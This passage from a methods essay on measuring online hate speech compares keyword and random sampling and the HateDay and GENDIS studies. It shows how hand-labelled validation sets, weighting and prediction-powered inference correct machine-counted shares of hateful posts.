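| | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets flagged |
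|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 65 of 119 (55%) | 88 of 518 (17%) |
| Without one | 4 of 15 (27%) | 11 of 294 (4%) |

Fifteen hateful tweets are too few to estimate recall firmly, but BERT clearly flagged harmless tweets much more often when they contained a listed word. Moving from a keyword sample to a random one can therefore lower the false positive rate as well as recall and prevalence.

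In the following invented example, 1 per cent of a platform's 100,000 posts are hateful, and a keyword list finds a fifth of those.

| | Posts | Hateful | Hateful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a keyword | 2,000 | 200 | 180 | 270 | 40% | 90% |
| Without one | 98,000 | 800 | 240 | 480 | 33% | 30% |
| All posts | 100,000 | 1,000 | 420 | 750 | 36% | 42% |

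A test on posts with a keyword would give a recall of 90 per cent, more than twice the true figure. Its false positive rate would be 270 / 1,800 = 15 per cent. With these rates and a prevalence of 1 per cent, the formula gives a precision of 6 per cent for the whole platform, but the true precision is 36 per cent. The estimate is too low because the classifier seldom flags harmless posts that lack a keyword. Correcting a keyword test for prevalence alone can therefore make precision look much worse than it is while leaving recall much too high.

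### HateDay: one day of Twitter

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the Nigerian approach to eight languages and four countries. They started with all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, removed retweets, and drew a random set of 20,000 tweets for each language and country, or 240,000 in all. The languages were Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The countries were India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people tweet mostly in English.

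Three annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. They agreed unanimously on 93.4 per cent, though high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all tweets are harmless. The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7 per cent and ranged from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

The team compared classifiers on these tweets, on existing research datasets and on HateCheck, a collection of short texts that test known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers. Average precision was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on the research datasets and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets. The size of the drop varied with the language, as these scores for the Perspective API show:

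| Language | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |

In English, the score fell from over 50 per cent to 10.1 per cent. The French score hardly changed, although hate was rare in French too. One reason may be that French had the fewest offensive tweets per hateful tweet. Offensive tweets share swear words and insults with hateful ones. On average, they made up 32 per cent of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each set scored as most hateful. Tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it also scored highly.

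Scores are also low because research datasets and Twitter users concentrate on different targets. Attacks on political groups made up 66 per cent of the hate in the German set, but few research datasets cover them. Across the twelve sets, classifiers did better where the targets in the research datasets more closely matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). Part of the mismatch comes from different definitions of hate. Tonneau and colleagues counted a tweet calling the Greens vermin as hateful, while a classifier built to find attacks on ethnic or religious groups could reasonably ignore it.

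Lower prevalence alone could explain much of the fall from 40 to 9.4 per cent. Researchers could check this by removing hateful posts at random from the older datasets until 0.7 per cent of posts were hateful, then retesting the classifiers. Any remaining gap would come from differences in the posts or their labels. The random sets also contain few hateful tweets, only 31 for Kenya, so small differences between countries could be due to chance.

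### How many posts people would have to review

Tonneau and colleagues concluded that the classifiers they tested were too inaccurate to remove tweets automatically. In none of the twelve sets could the best classifier reach a precision and a recall above 50 per cent at the same time. The alternative is for people to review whatever a classifier flags, in which case the workload is:

share of posts to review = recall × prevalence / precision

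With the 80 per cent recall, 1 per cent prevalence and 14 per cent precision from the start of this section, people would review nearly 6 per cent of all posts. With the real classifiers, catching over 80 per cent of hateful tweets would mean reading at least 10 per cent of all tweets, which is 19,300 a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. Reading 1 per cent would catch only 20 to 40 per cent of the hateful tweets in most sets. In the earlier Nigerian study, reading 1 per cent caught 60 per cent, but reading the next 9 per cent added only 16 points.

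The same group became more optimistic in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which used 540,000 tweets from the same day and Twitter's own definition of hateful conduct. Only 0.29 per cent of the tweets met that definition. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found most of them but also flagged far too many harmless ones. Other classifiers, however, ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2 per cent of scores.

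The researchers then simulated a system in which reviewers first read tweets that had both high scores and many early likes, replies and shares. They estimated that preventing 80 per cent of engagement with hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue. This is consistent with the earlier finding, which was about catching 80 per cent of all hateful tweets. That target includes tweets nobody sees, which reviewers can ignore if the aim is to reduce exposure.

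### Why teams still search by keyword

Training a classifier takes many hateful examples. Razo and Kübler note that a classifier trained on too few abusive posts tends to classify everything as harmless. The keyword sample in the Nigerian study contained about 530 hateful tweets. At a prevalence of 0.16 per cent, finding that many at random would have meant labelling about 325,000 tweets instead of 1,607.

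*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) suggests that training on collections with a lot of abuse may instead produce too many false positives. A team can reduce that problem by choosing the classifier's cut-off on a random sample, but this will not teach the classifier to recognise hate that the keywords missed.

Tonneau and colleagues started with the keyword sample to find more varied examples. They trained a classifier on it, ran the classifier on 100 million tweets and had people label 100 of those it scored highly. They added these to the training data and repeated the process 25 times. This is active learning, in which a classifier helps choose the next examples to label. Among the hateful tweets found this way, 72.5 per cent had none of the original keywords, compared with 7.5 per cent in the keyword sample. With equal numbers of training tweets,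 classifiers trained on the more varied set did better on the random sample.

### GENDIS: three samples in one test set

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) combines random and keyword sampling in a single test set of 9,600 YouTube comments on popular channels from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. The study therefore measures how people talk about gender rather than how much hate speech they post.

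The dataset has 3,200 comments for each country. The team found 1,500 of them with a list of gender-related keywords, to get enough relevant comments. It drew another 1,500 at random from all comments, to estimate prevalence and to test models in realistic conditions. The last 200 contain none of the keywords and are used to test whether models work without them. About 66 per cent of the keyword comments referred to gender, compared with 24 per cent of the random ones in Kenya, 30 per cent in India and 35 per cent in Nigeria.

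The table gives F1 scores averaged over the categories. SetFit and XLM-R are small classifiers that the team trained on its own labels, while the GPT models received only instructions.

| Model | Refers to gender: all comments | Random only | Attitude: all comments | Random only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| XLM-R | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
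| GPT-5 nano | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

These models recognised references to gender about equally well in comments found by keyword and in comments drawn at random, which suggests that the keywords did not distort this result much. But references to gender are common even in random comments, at 30 per cent compared with 46 per cent in the keyword test. Hate speech is far rarer, so its results could differ much more between the two tests.

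Attitudes were harder to judge in the random comments, especially for GPT-5.4. It was best at recognising negative comments, which made up 46 per cent of those with an agreed attitude in the full set but only 18 per cent in the random comments. When negative comments are rarer, mistaking neutral comments for negative lowers a model's precision more, which may explain much of the drop. GPT-5.4 did better than XLM-R on the full set but worse on the random comments, so relying on a keyword-heavy test can sometimes mean choosing the wrong model.

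The full set includes the random comments, so the difference between keyword and random comments is probably larger than the difference shown in the table. Koch and colleagues do not give a separate score for the 600 comments without keywords, so it is unclear how well the models handled them.

### Weighting a mixed sample

GENDIS keeps a random part for realistic scores. A team that knows each post's chance of selection can instead combine all the parts into one estimate. A post with a one in 20 chance then counts as 20 posts. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

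Suppose a team samples the invented platform's 100,000 posts. It reads half of the posts that contain a keyword and a twentieth of the rest, and both samples happen to be perfectly representative.

| | Posts read | Hateful | Hateful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a keyword | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 135 | 2 |
| Without one | 4,900 | 40 | 12 | 24 | 20 |

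The estimated number of hateful posts is 100 × 2 + 40 × 20 = 1,000. The classifier caught an estimated 90 × 2 + 12 × 20 = 420 of them, so its recall is 42 per cent. It also flagged an estimated 135 × 2 + 24 × 20 = 750 harmless posts, so its precision is 420 / 1,170, or 36 per cent. The count, recall and precision all match the true figures. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 102 / 140, or 73 per cent.

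The team has found 140 hateful posts, compared with about 59 expected in a simple random sample of 5,900. It can also train a classifier on such a collection, as long as it tests the classifier on different posts. But nearly all the extra examples contain keywords, and the 40 hateful posts without one have to represent 800. If the classifier had flagged 15 of those 40 instead of 12, estimated recall would have been 48 per cent. The number of posts a team should label therefore depends on which part of the sample is most uncertain.

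Every post must also have some chance of selection. A keyword search gives posts without the keywords no chance, and weighting cannot correct for that. The method Rahman and colleagues used to find varied examples has the same problem. They ran several classifiers on a large random sample and picked tweets that at least one classifier flagged as likely to be hateful. This raised the share of hateful tweets to 14 per cent without a keyword filter, but tweets that no classifier flagged could never be selected.

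Test posts can be selected without using keywords. For each language, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* uses 30,000 tweets drawn at random and another 15,000 drawn with probability proportional to the likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes. The random sample represents what people posted that day, while the weighted sample is closer to what people saw.

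## What a hand-labelled validation set can establish

In August 2026 the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, reported that 71.9 per cent of a set of posts on X containing the word "Jew" were hostile toward Jews. Its *Snapshot Study* covers 963 posts from 12 hours on 2 and 3 August. A model trained to detect antisemitism classed 692 as hostile, 245 as neutral and 26 as positive. The Jewish Chronicle's article on the study, Ben-David's *Nearly three-quarters of daily X posts mentioning Jews were antisemitic* (2026), gives 682 hostile posts, which must be a misprint because the three figures would then add up to 953 rather than 963.

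A post counted as hostile if it presented Jews negatively or spoke about them "in an antisemitic way", which included slurs, conspiracy theories, dehumanising language and calls for harm. The quoted phrase is circular and leaves the definition of antisemitism to the model. Some posts, such as one that called for completing the Holocaust, would be hateful under any definition. A model could easily misclassify others, such as those that report abuse. For example, it might label this invented post hostile because of its tone: "Somebody yelled 'Jew' at my grandfather on the tram again. He's 84."

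The Movement's staff reviewed a sample of the model's labels, but the Movement does not say how many they checked or how many were wrong. With those numbers, a reader could correct the 71.9 per cent.

### Correcting a measured share

The correction needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of hostile posts that the model labels hostile, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of all other posts that it labels not hostile. The posts that the model labels hostile are the hostile ones it catches plus its false alarms:

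measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The error rates in this table are invented.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share when the model reports 71.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 74% |
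| 0.95 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 89% |

In the first row, the hostile posts that the model misses roughly cancel out its false alarms, so the measured share is nearly right. In the second, the model flags half of all harmless posts, and the true share is just under half. In the third, the model flags posts conservatively, and the true share is much higher than the Movement reported.

A small validation set would narrow this down. Suppose people read 100 of the 692 posts the model called hostile and 100 of the other 271, and judge 80 of the first hundred and 10 of the second to be hostile. The estimated number of hostile posts is then 692 × 0.80 + 271 × 0.10 ≈ 581, or 60 per cent of the 963, give or take about six points. The same readings imply a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.64, which also give 60 per cent when put into the formula. The readers need the second hundred to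 estimate how many hostile posts the model missed. With only 963 posts, one person could instead read them all in eight hours, at half a minute per post.

The formula is much less dependable when hostile posts are rare. If 1 per cent of posts are hostile, a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 will label 5.85 per cent of posts hostile, and most of those labels will be wrong. With the correct error rates, the formula recovers the true figure of 1 per cent. But if the specificity estimated from the validation set is 0.96, the formula gives 2.2 per cent, and if the estimate is 0.94, the result is below zero. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 harmless posts.

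### Which posts the count describes

Even a perfect correction would apply only to those 963 posts. The Movement does not explain how it chose them. X users very probably posted such a common word more than 963 times in 12 hours, so the posts are presumably a sample, and the result depends on the sampling method.

For the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Snapshot Investigation Finds Antisemitism Running Rampant on X*, in October 2025, researchers read the first 100 English posts that X's search returned for "Jew" and judged 54 of them offensive toward Jews. A month earlier, they had counted 82 out of 100. If these were random samples, a gap of 28 points would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But the first 100 results at one moment may come from a handful of arguments, and the order in which X lists posts also affects which ones the researchers read. Although people judged the posts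 in both counts, the results differ too much to show what share of such posts is usually offensive.

Other researchers have found much lower shares with similar keywords. The Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism's *Conversations About Jews on Twitter* puts the antisemitic share of tweets containing "Jews" at 10.7 per cent in 2020. Ron, Levi and colleagues (2023) labelled 1,050 tweets from June 2022 by hand for *Factoring Hate Speech*, half found by searching for neutral words about Jews and half by searching for slurs. The annotators marked 181 tweets (17 per cent) as abuse and used four rarer categories, such as Holocaust denial, 52 times in total. At most 22 per cent of the tweets were therefore hateful, and fewer if any tweet fell into more than one category. One tweet containing a slur fell into no category because its author was only complaining that a fan of a television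 series had used the slur against them.

Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the gap between these figures and 71.9 per cent. If the true share in August 2026 was 20 per cent and the model caught 95 per cent of hostile posts, it would also have had to flag two-thirds of the harmless ones to reach 71.9 per cent. The earlier figures date from before Musk bought the platform, and several studies found more hate there afterwards. The choice of words also differs. People use the singular "Jew" as an insult more readily than the plural, and slurs, including this use of "Jew", made up 41 per cent of the offensive posts in the October count. Ron and colleagues' tweets included replies, which did not have to contain any of the search terms. A validation set for the 963 posts could show how much of the gap comes from the model's errors, but dividing the rest between these causes would require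 comparable samples from each year.

### Counting posts about South Asians

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Rising Tide of Anti-South Asian Hate in the United States* (2026) counts hateful posts instead of calculating a share. It found about 542,360 on X between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Mullick's *Anti-South Asian hate rises across US online platforms* (2026). The researchers tracked recurring slurs and narratives, then reviewed posts to exclude criticism that did not meet the United Nations definition of hate speech, Dominican Republic Post reports in *Anti-South Asian ‘hate speech’ has exploded online in US, report finds* (2026). The UN definition is clearer than the Combat Antisemitism Movement's, and the review should have raised precision.

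Such a review cannot add hateful posts that the search missed. One slur for Indians and its variants appeared in about 30 per cent of the posts, but posts that expressed the same contempt in words nobody was tracking would not be in the total. If the researchers examined every post carefully, the count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Reading all 542,360 posts at ten seconds each would have taken about 1,500 hours. If they examined only a sample, readers would need its error rate to judge the rest.

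The most widely reported finding was that the monthly number of posts rose by 240 per cent, from 12,904 in January 2024 to 43,843 in June 2026. But January 2024 was a quiet month. The rise is 156 per cent from the 2024 monthly average of about 17,100, and 75 per cent from January 2025. Falling precision is unlikely to account for all of the 240 per cent rise, because precision would have had to fall to 29 per cent of its original level. Reading a few hundred posts from each end of the period would show whether precision had fallen.

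Language models have made much larger counts possible. The Jewish Council for Public Affairs' *A Home for Hate* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to identify antisemitic posts on X and found 679,584 in the year to January 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Like a hashtag count, this figure can be corrected by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. If GPT-4's precision was 80 per cent and its recall 60 per cent, there were about 906,000 antisemitic posts among those it searched. If the figures were 60 and 90 per cent, there were about 453,000. Without a validation set to estimate precision and recall, 679,584 is therefore a much less exact estimate than it appears.

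Stop AAPI Hate's *The State of Anti-South Asian Hate* (2026) combines online monitoring of slurs and threats with a survey of 306 South Asian adults and reports from people who had experienced hate. If the survey and monitoring results are consistent, they provide better evidence than two counts of the same words.

### Combining many machine labels with a few hand labels

Two statistical methods from 2023 use hand labels to correct machine labels and then keep both. Prediction-powered inference starts with the machine's result for all posts and adjusts it by the machine's average error on a random sample that people have read:

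estimate = machine's share in all posts + (readers' share in the sample − machine's share in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 32 per cent of 100,000 posts about Valdia as hostile. People read a random sample of 500 from the full 100,000 and label 120 (24 per cent) as hostile, while the model labels 150 of the same 500 (30 per cent) as hostile. The model's share is six points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all posts is 32 − 6 = 26 per cent. The readers' figure of 24 per cent is slightly too low because the sample happened to contain too few of the posts that the model flags, and the method corrects for this.

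The estimate is also more precise. If the model wrongly flagged 45 of the 500 posts and missed 15 hostile ones, the 95 per cent interval would be plus or minus 3.0 points, compared with 3.7 points from the 500 hand labels alone. Reaching 3.0 points without the model would take about 780 hand labels, so the model saves the team from reading about 280 posts, a useful but modest saving. A worse model saves less. If it disagreed with the readers on more than about 19 per cent of posts, rather than the 12 per cent here, adding the machine labels would make the estimate less precise than using the hand labels alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor model less weight.

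Design-based supervised learning makes the correction post by post, so that researchers can use the corrected labels in a further analysis, such as a regression that tests whether hostility rose after an event. Posts that nobody reads keep the machine label, which is 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. For the others:

corrected label = machine label + (hand label − machine label) / chance of selection for reading

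Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 harmless posts, and each post has a one in 20 chance of being selected for people to read. On average, people read one of the 20. The other 19 keep the label 1, and the one they read gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19. A label of −19 makes no sense for a single post, but the 20 labels add up to 0, which is the correct number of hostile posts.

This works even if the model makes more mistakes after the event than before. A model that misclassified critics of #StopIslam as supporters would have done so after the Brussels attacks. As with a weighted sample, every post must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A bad model then makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

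### How many posts to read

The precision of a hashtag is fairly cheap to measure. If p is the share of hateful posts in a random sample of n posts with the hashtag, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a hashtag with a precision of 50 per cent, a sample of 400 hand-labelled posts gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many posts, so a margin of 2.5 points requires 1,600. With 100 posts, the margin is about ten points. These margins are almost the same whether the hashtag has 20,000 posts or 20 million.

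Comparing two periods requires labelling more posts, because both precision estimates are uncertain. With 400 posts from each period and a precision near 50 per cent, the margin of error for the difference is about seven points, which would often be enough. In the study of Trump's followers, a drop in the hashtags' precision from 90 to 77 per cent on days when he tweeted about Muslims could have produced the smaller of the two estimated effects. By labelling 200 tweets from each kind of day, the researchers could have measured such a drop to within about seven points, and would almost certainly have noticed it.

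Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on hateful posts that lack the hashtag, and these can be very rare. Suppose 1,000 posts have #StopValdia and 99,000 don't. A team reads all 1,000 posts with the hashtag and finds 500 hateful ones. It then reads 1,000 of the others, chosen at random, and finds five. From this, the team estimates that 495 of the 99,000 posts are hateful and that recall is 500 / 995, or about 50 per cent.

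But the team could easily have found two or ten hateful posts instead of five. An exact calculation, which is a little more cautious than Wilson's formula when the numbers are this small, puts the hateful share of the other posts between 0.16 and 1.16 per cent. That is about 160 to 1,150 hateful posts, which puts recall between 30 and 76 per cent. If the team read 10,000 posts and found 50 hateful ones, recall could still be between 43 and 58 per cent.

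Even if a random sample of 1,000 posts contains no hateful ones, the true share could be as high as about three in 1,000. That would be nearly 300 hateful posts among 99,000, so recall could be as low as 63 per cent.

Readers' mistakes also matter here. A reader who wrongly calls one harmless post in 200 hateful is very accurate by ordinary standards. Yet this reader would label about five posts in 1,000 hateful even if none were, and the team would conclude that the hashtag missed half of the hateful posts. Before calculating recall, the team should therefore have other people reread every post that the first reader called hateful, which takes only a few minutes for five posts.

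### Labelling tweets by who wrote them

Hand-labelling sometimes shows that a proxy label is excellent. The Pew Research Center used keywords to find posts that mentioned Asian Americans, and human coders' labels matched the keyword labels 99.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.99. But these keywords were used to label a topic, and a post that contains a group's name nearly always mentions the group.

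In *Countering hate on social media*, Garland, Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues (2020) labelled German tweets according to which of two rival groups the account was associated with. Reconquista Germanica was an organised far-right group that disrupted political discussions and promoted the party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Reconquista Internet formed in April 2018 to oppose it. The researchers identified members partly by symbols and slogans in their profiles. They labelled 4.7 million tweets from 2,120 members of Reconquista Germanica as hate and 4.3 million from 1,472 accounts linked to Reconquista Internet as counterspeech, regardless of the tweet's content.

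The researchers removed hashtags and usernames from the tweets and trained classifiers to tell the two groups' tweets apart. A panel of 25 classifiers gave each tweet a score from 0 for counterspeech to 1 for hate. On test sets with equal numbers of tweets from each group, the panel had an F1 of 0.76. When it labelled only the 15 per cent of tweets with the most confident scores, its F1 was 0.98. But the test labels were also based on group membership, so these scores measure how well the panel identified which group had written a tweet.

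To test whether the panel's scores were related to hate, the researchers recruited 55 German-speaking judges (28, according to their later paper) to rate 5,000 tweets from 1, "very likely counter speech", to 5, "very likely hate speech". The panel's scores correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.94 overall, 0.96 for tweets the panel classified as hate and 0.75 for those it classified as counterspeech. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose in a straight line with the scores. This is much better evidence than most users of proxy labels offer, and it shows that the panel had learned something about hateful language in general from the membership labels.

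The 0.96 may still give too favourable an impression of how well the panel judged individual tweets. The researchers' chart shows the judges' average ratings for groups of tweets with similar scores, about 100 tweets to a group. If they also calculated the correlations from these averages, most of the disagreement about single tweets would have cancelled out. When ratings rise in a straight line with scores and r is the correlation for single tweets, the correlation for averages of m tweets is approximately:

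correlation of averages = 1 / √(1 + (1/r² − 1) / m)

Averaging over m = 100 tweets raises a modest single-tweet correlation of 0.5 to 0.985, and even one of 0.27 to 0.94. The true single-tweet correlation could be much higher than 0.27, but we can't tell from the averages.

A correlation also does not measure precision. If the judges had rated every tweet one point lower, the correlation would be the same, although far fewer tweets would count as hate. Calculating precision would require knowing how many tweets above the panel's cut-off the judges considered hateful. The 5,000 tweets were spread evenly over the range of scores, so each would also have to be weighted by how common its score was.

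In a later paper, *Impact and Dynamics of Hate and Counter Speech Online* (2021), Garland, Young and colleagues acknowledge that they were using "proxies" and were really classifying speech typical of each group. They also checked which words marked each kind of tweet, and three of them read a large sample. In one tweet they give as an example of typical counterspeech, the writer argues that anyone who votes for the AfD votes for Nazis. A judge might well see that as ordinary political abuse, which may be one reason the correlation was lower for counterspeech.

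The later paper applied the panel to 181,370 Twitter conversations from 2015 to 2018. Before Reconquista Internet became active in May 2018, about 30 per cent of the tweets were classified as hate and 13 per cent as counterspeech. By the autumn, the figures were about 25 and 21 to 22 per cent. The labels could account for part of the rise in counterspeech. One of the words most typical of counterspeech was "Chemnitz", the name of a city where the far right held large rallies in late summer 2018, so the panel may have given plain news items about the city high scores for counterspeech during those weeks. The rise began in May, before the rallies, so this cannot explain all of it. Human ratings of a few hundred tweets from before and after the rallies would have shown how much it explains.

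### When readers disagree

All these calculations treat the hand label as correct. Suppose that three people read 400 posts with #StopValdia and apply the same guidelines.

| Readers who call the post hateful | Posts |
|---|---|
| All three | 120 |
| Two | 60 |
| One | 80 |
| None | 140 |

By majority vote, 180 posts are hateful, so the hashtag's precision is 45 per cent, with a margin of about five points. Precision falls to 30 per cent if all three readers must label a post hateful, and rises to 65 per cent if one is enough. The margin covers only sampling error, so reading 4,000 posts would shrink it but would not narrow the gap between 30 and 65 per cent. Clearer guidelines might narrow that gap if the readers disagree because they understand the rules differently. If they understand the rules and still disagree, the team should publish each reader's labels so that others can see how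 much the result depends on the voting rule.

The choice of readers can also change the labels. One account in the August study had a number in its name that neo-Nazis use as a code, and someone who didn't recognise it could mistake a veiled threat for a vague complaint. Staff of a group that campaigns against antisemitism are more likely to know such codes, but they may also be quicker than other readers to see hostility in an ambiguous post. Neither tendency is a reason to exclude them. A team that includes people with and without that background can measure how much their labels differ.

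Annotators also need to see enough of the conversation. Ron and colleagues' annotators judged each tweet by itself, and the researchers note that this misses replies that strongly agree with a hateful post. For example, "Couldn't have put it better myself" is harmless by itself but supports expelling Valdians when it replies to a post calling for that. If the model and the annotators both see only the reply, both will label it harmless, and the validation set will count the model's mistake as a correct answer.

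### Language models as annotators

A language model can apply a written definition to a million posts for far less money than people can. However, its results can change from one collection to the next, as GPT-5.4's did between keyword-rich and random YouTube comments. Researchers therefore still need to read some of the posts they want to count, even if the model scored well on a published dataset.

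An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of authors. Suppose a model has a specificity of 80 per cent for harmless posts in a dialect where people use a slur as a friendly greeting, and 98 per cent for other harmless posts. If a sixth of harmless posts are in that dialect, overall specificity is still 95 per cent. A validation set with 400 harmless posts would contain about 67 in the dialect, enough to estimate specificity there only to within about ten points. Researchers who want to measure the difference more precisely have to sample more posts by authors who use the dialect, but they often don't know who those authors are.

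Many studies do not report such checks. Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026) describes a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 35.7 per cent fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, although studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report one. 30.4 per cent fully addressed implicit hate, such as sarcasm and coded language.

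Language models are trained on much of the same text, so two models' mistakes are probably not independent. If a second model replaces the human readers in prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning, the correction moves the count towards what that model would label hateful rather than what people would.
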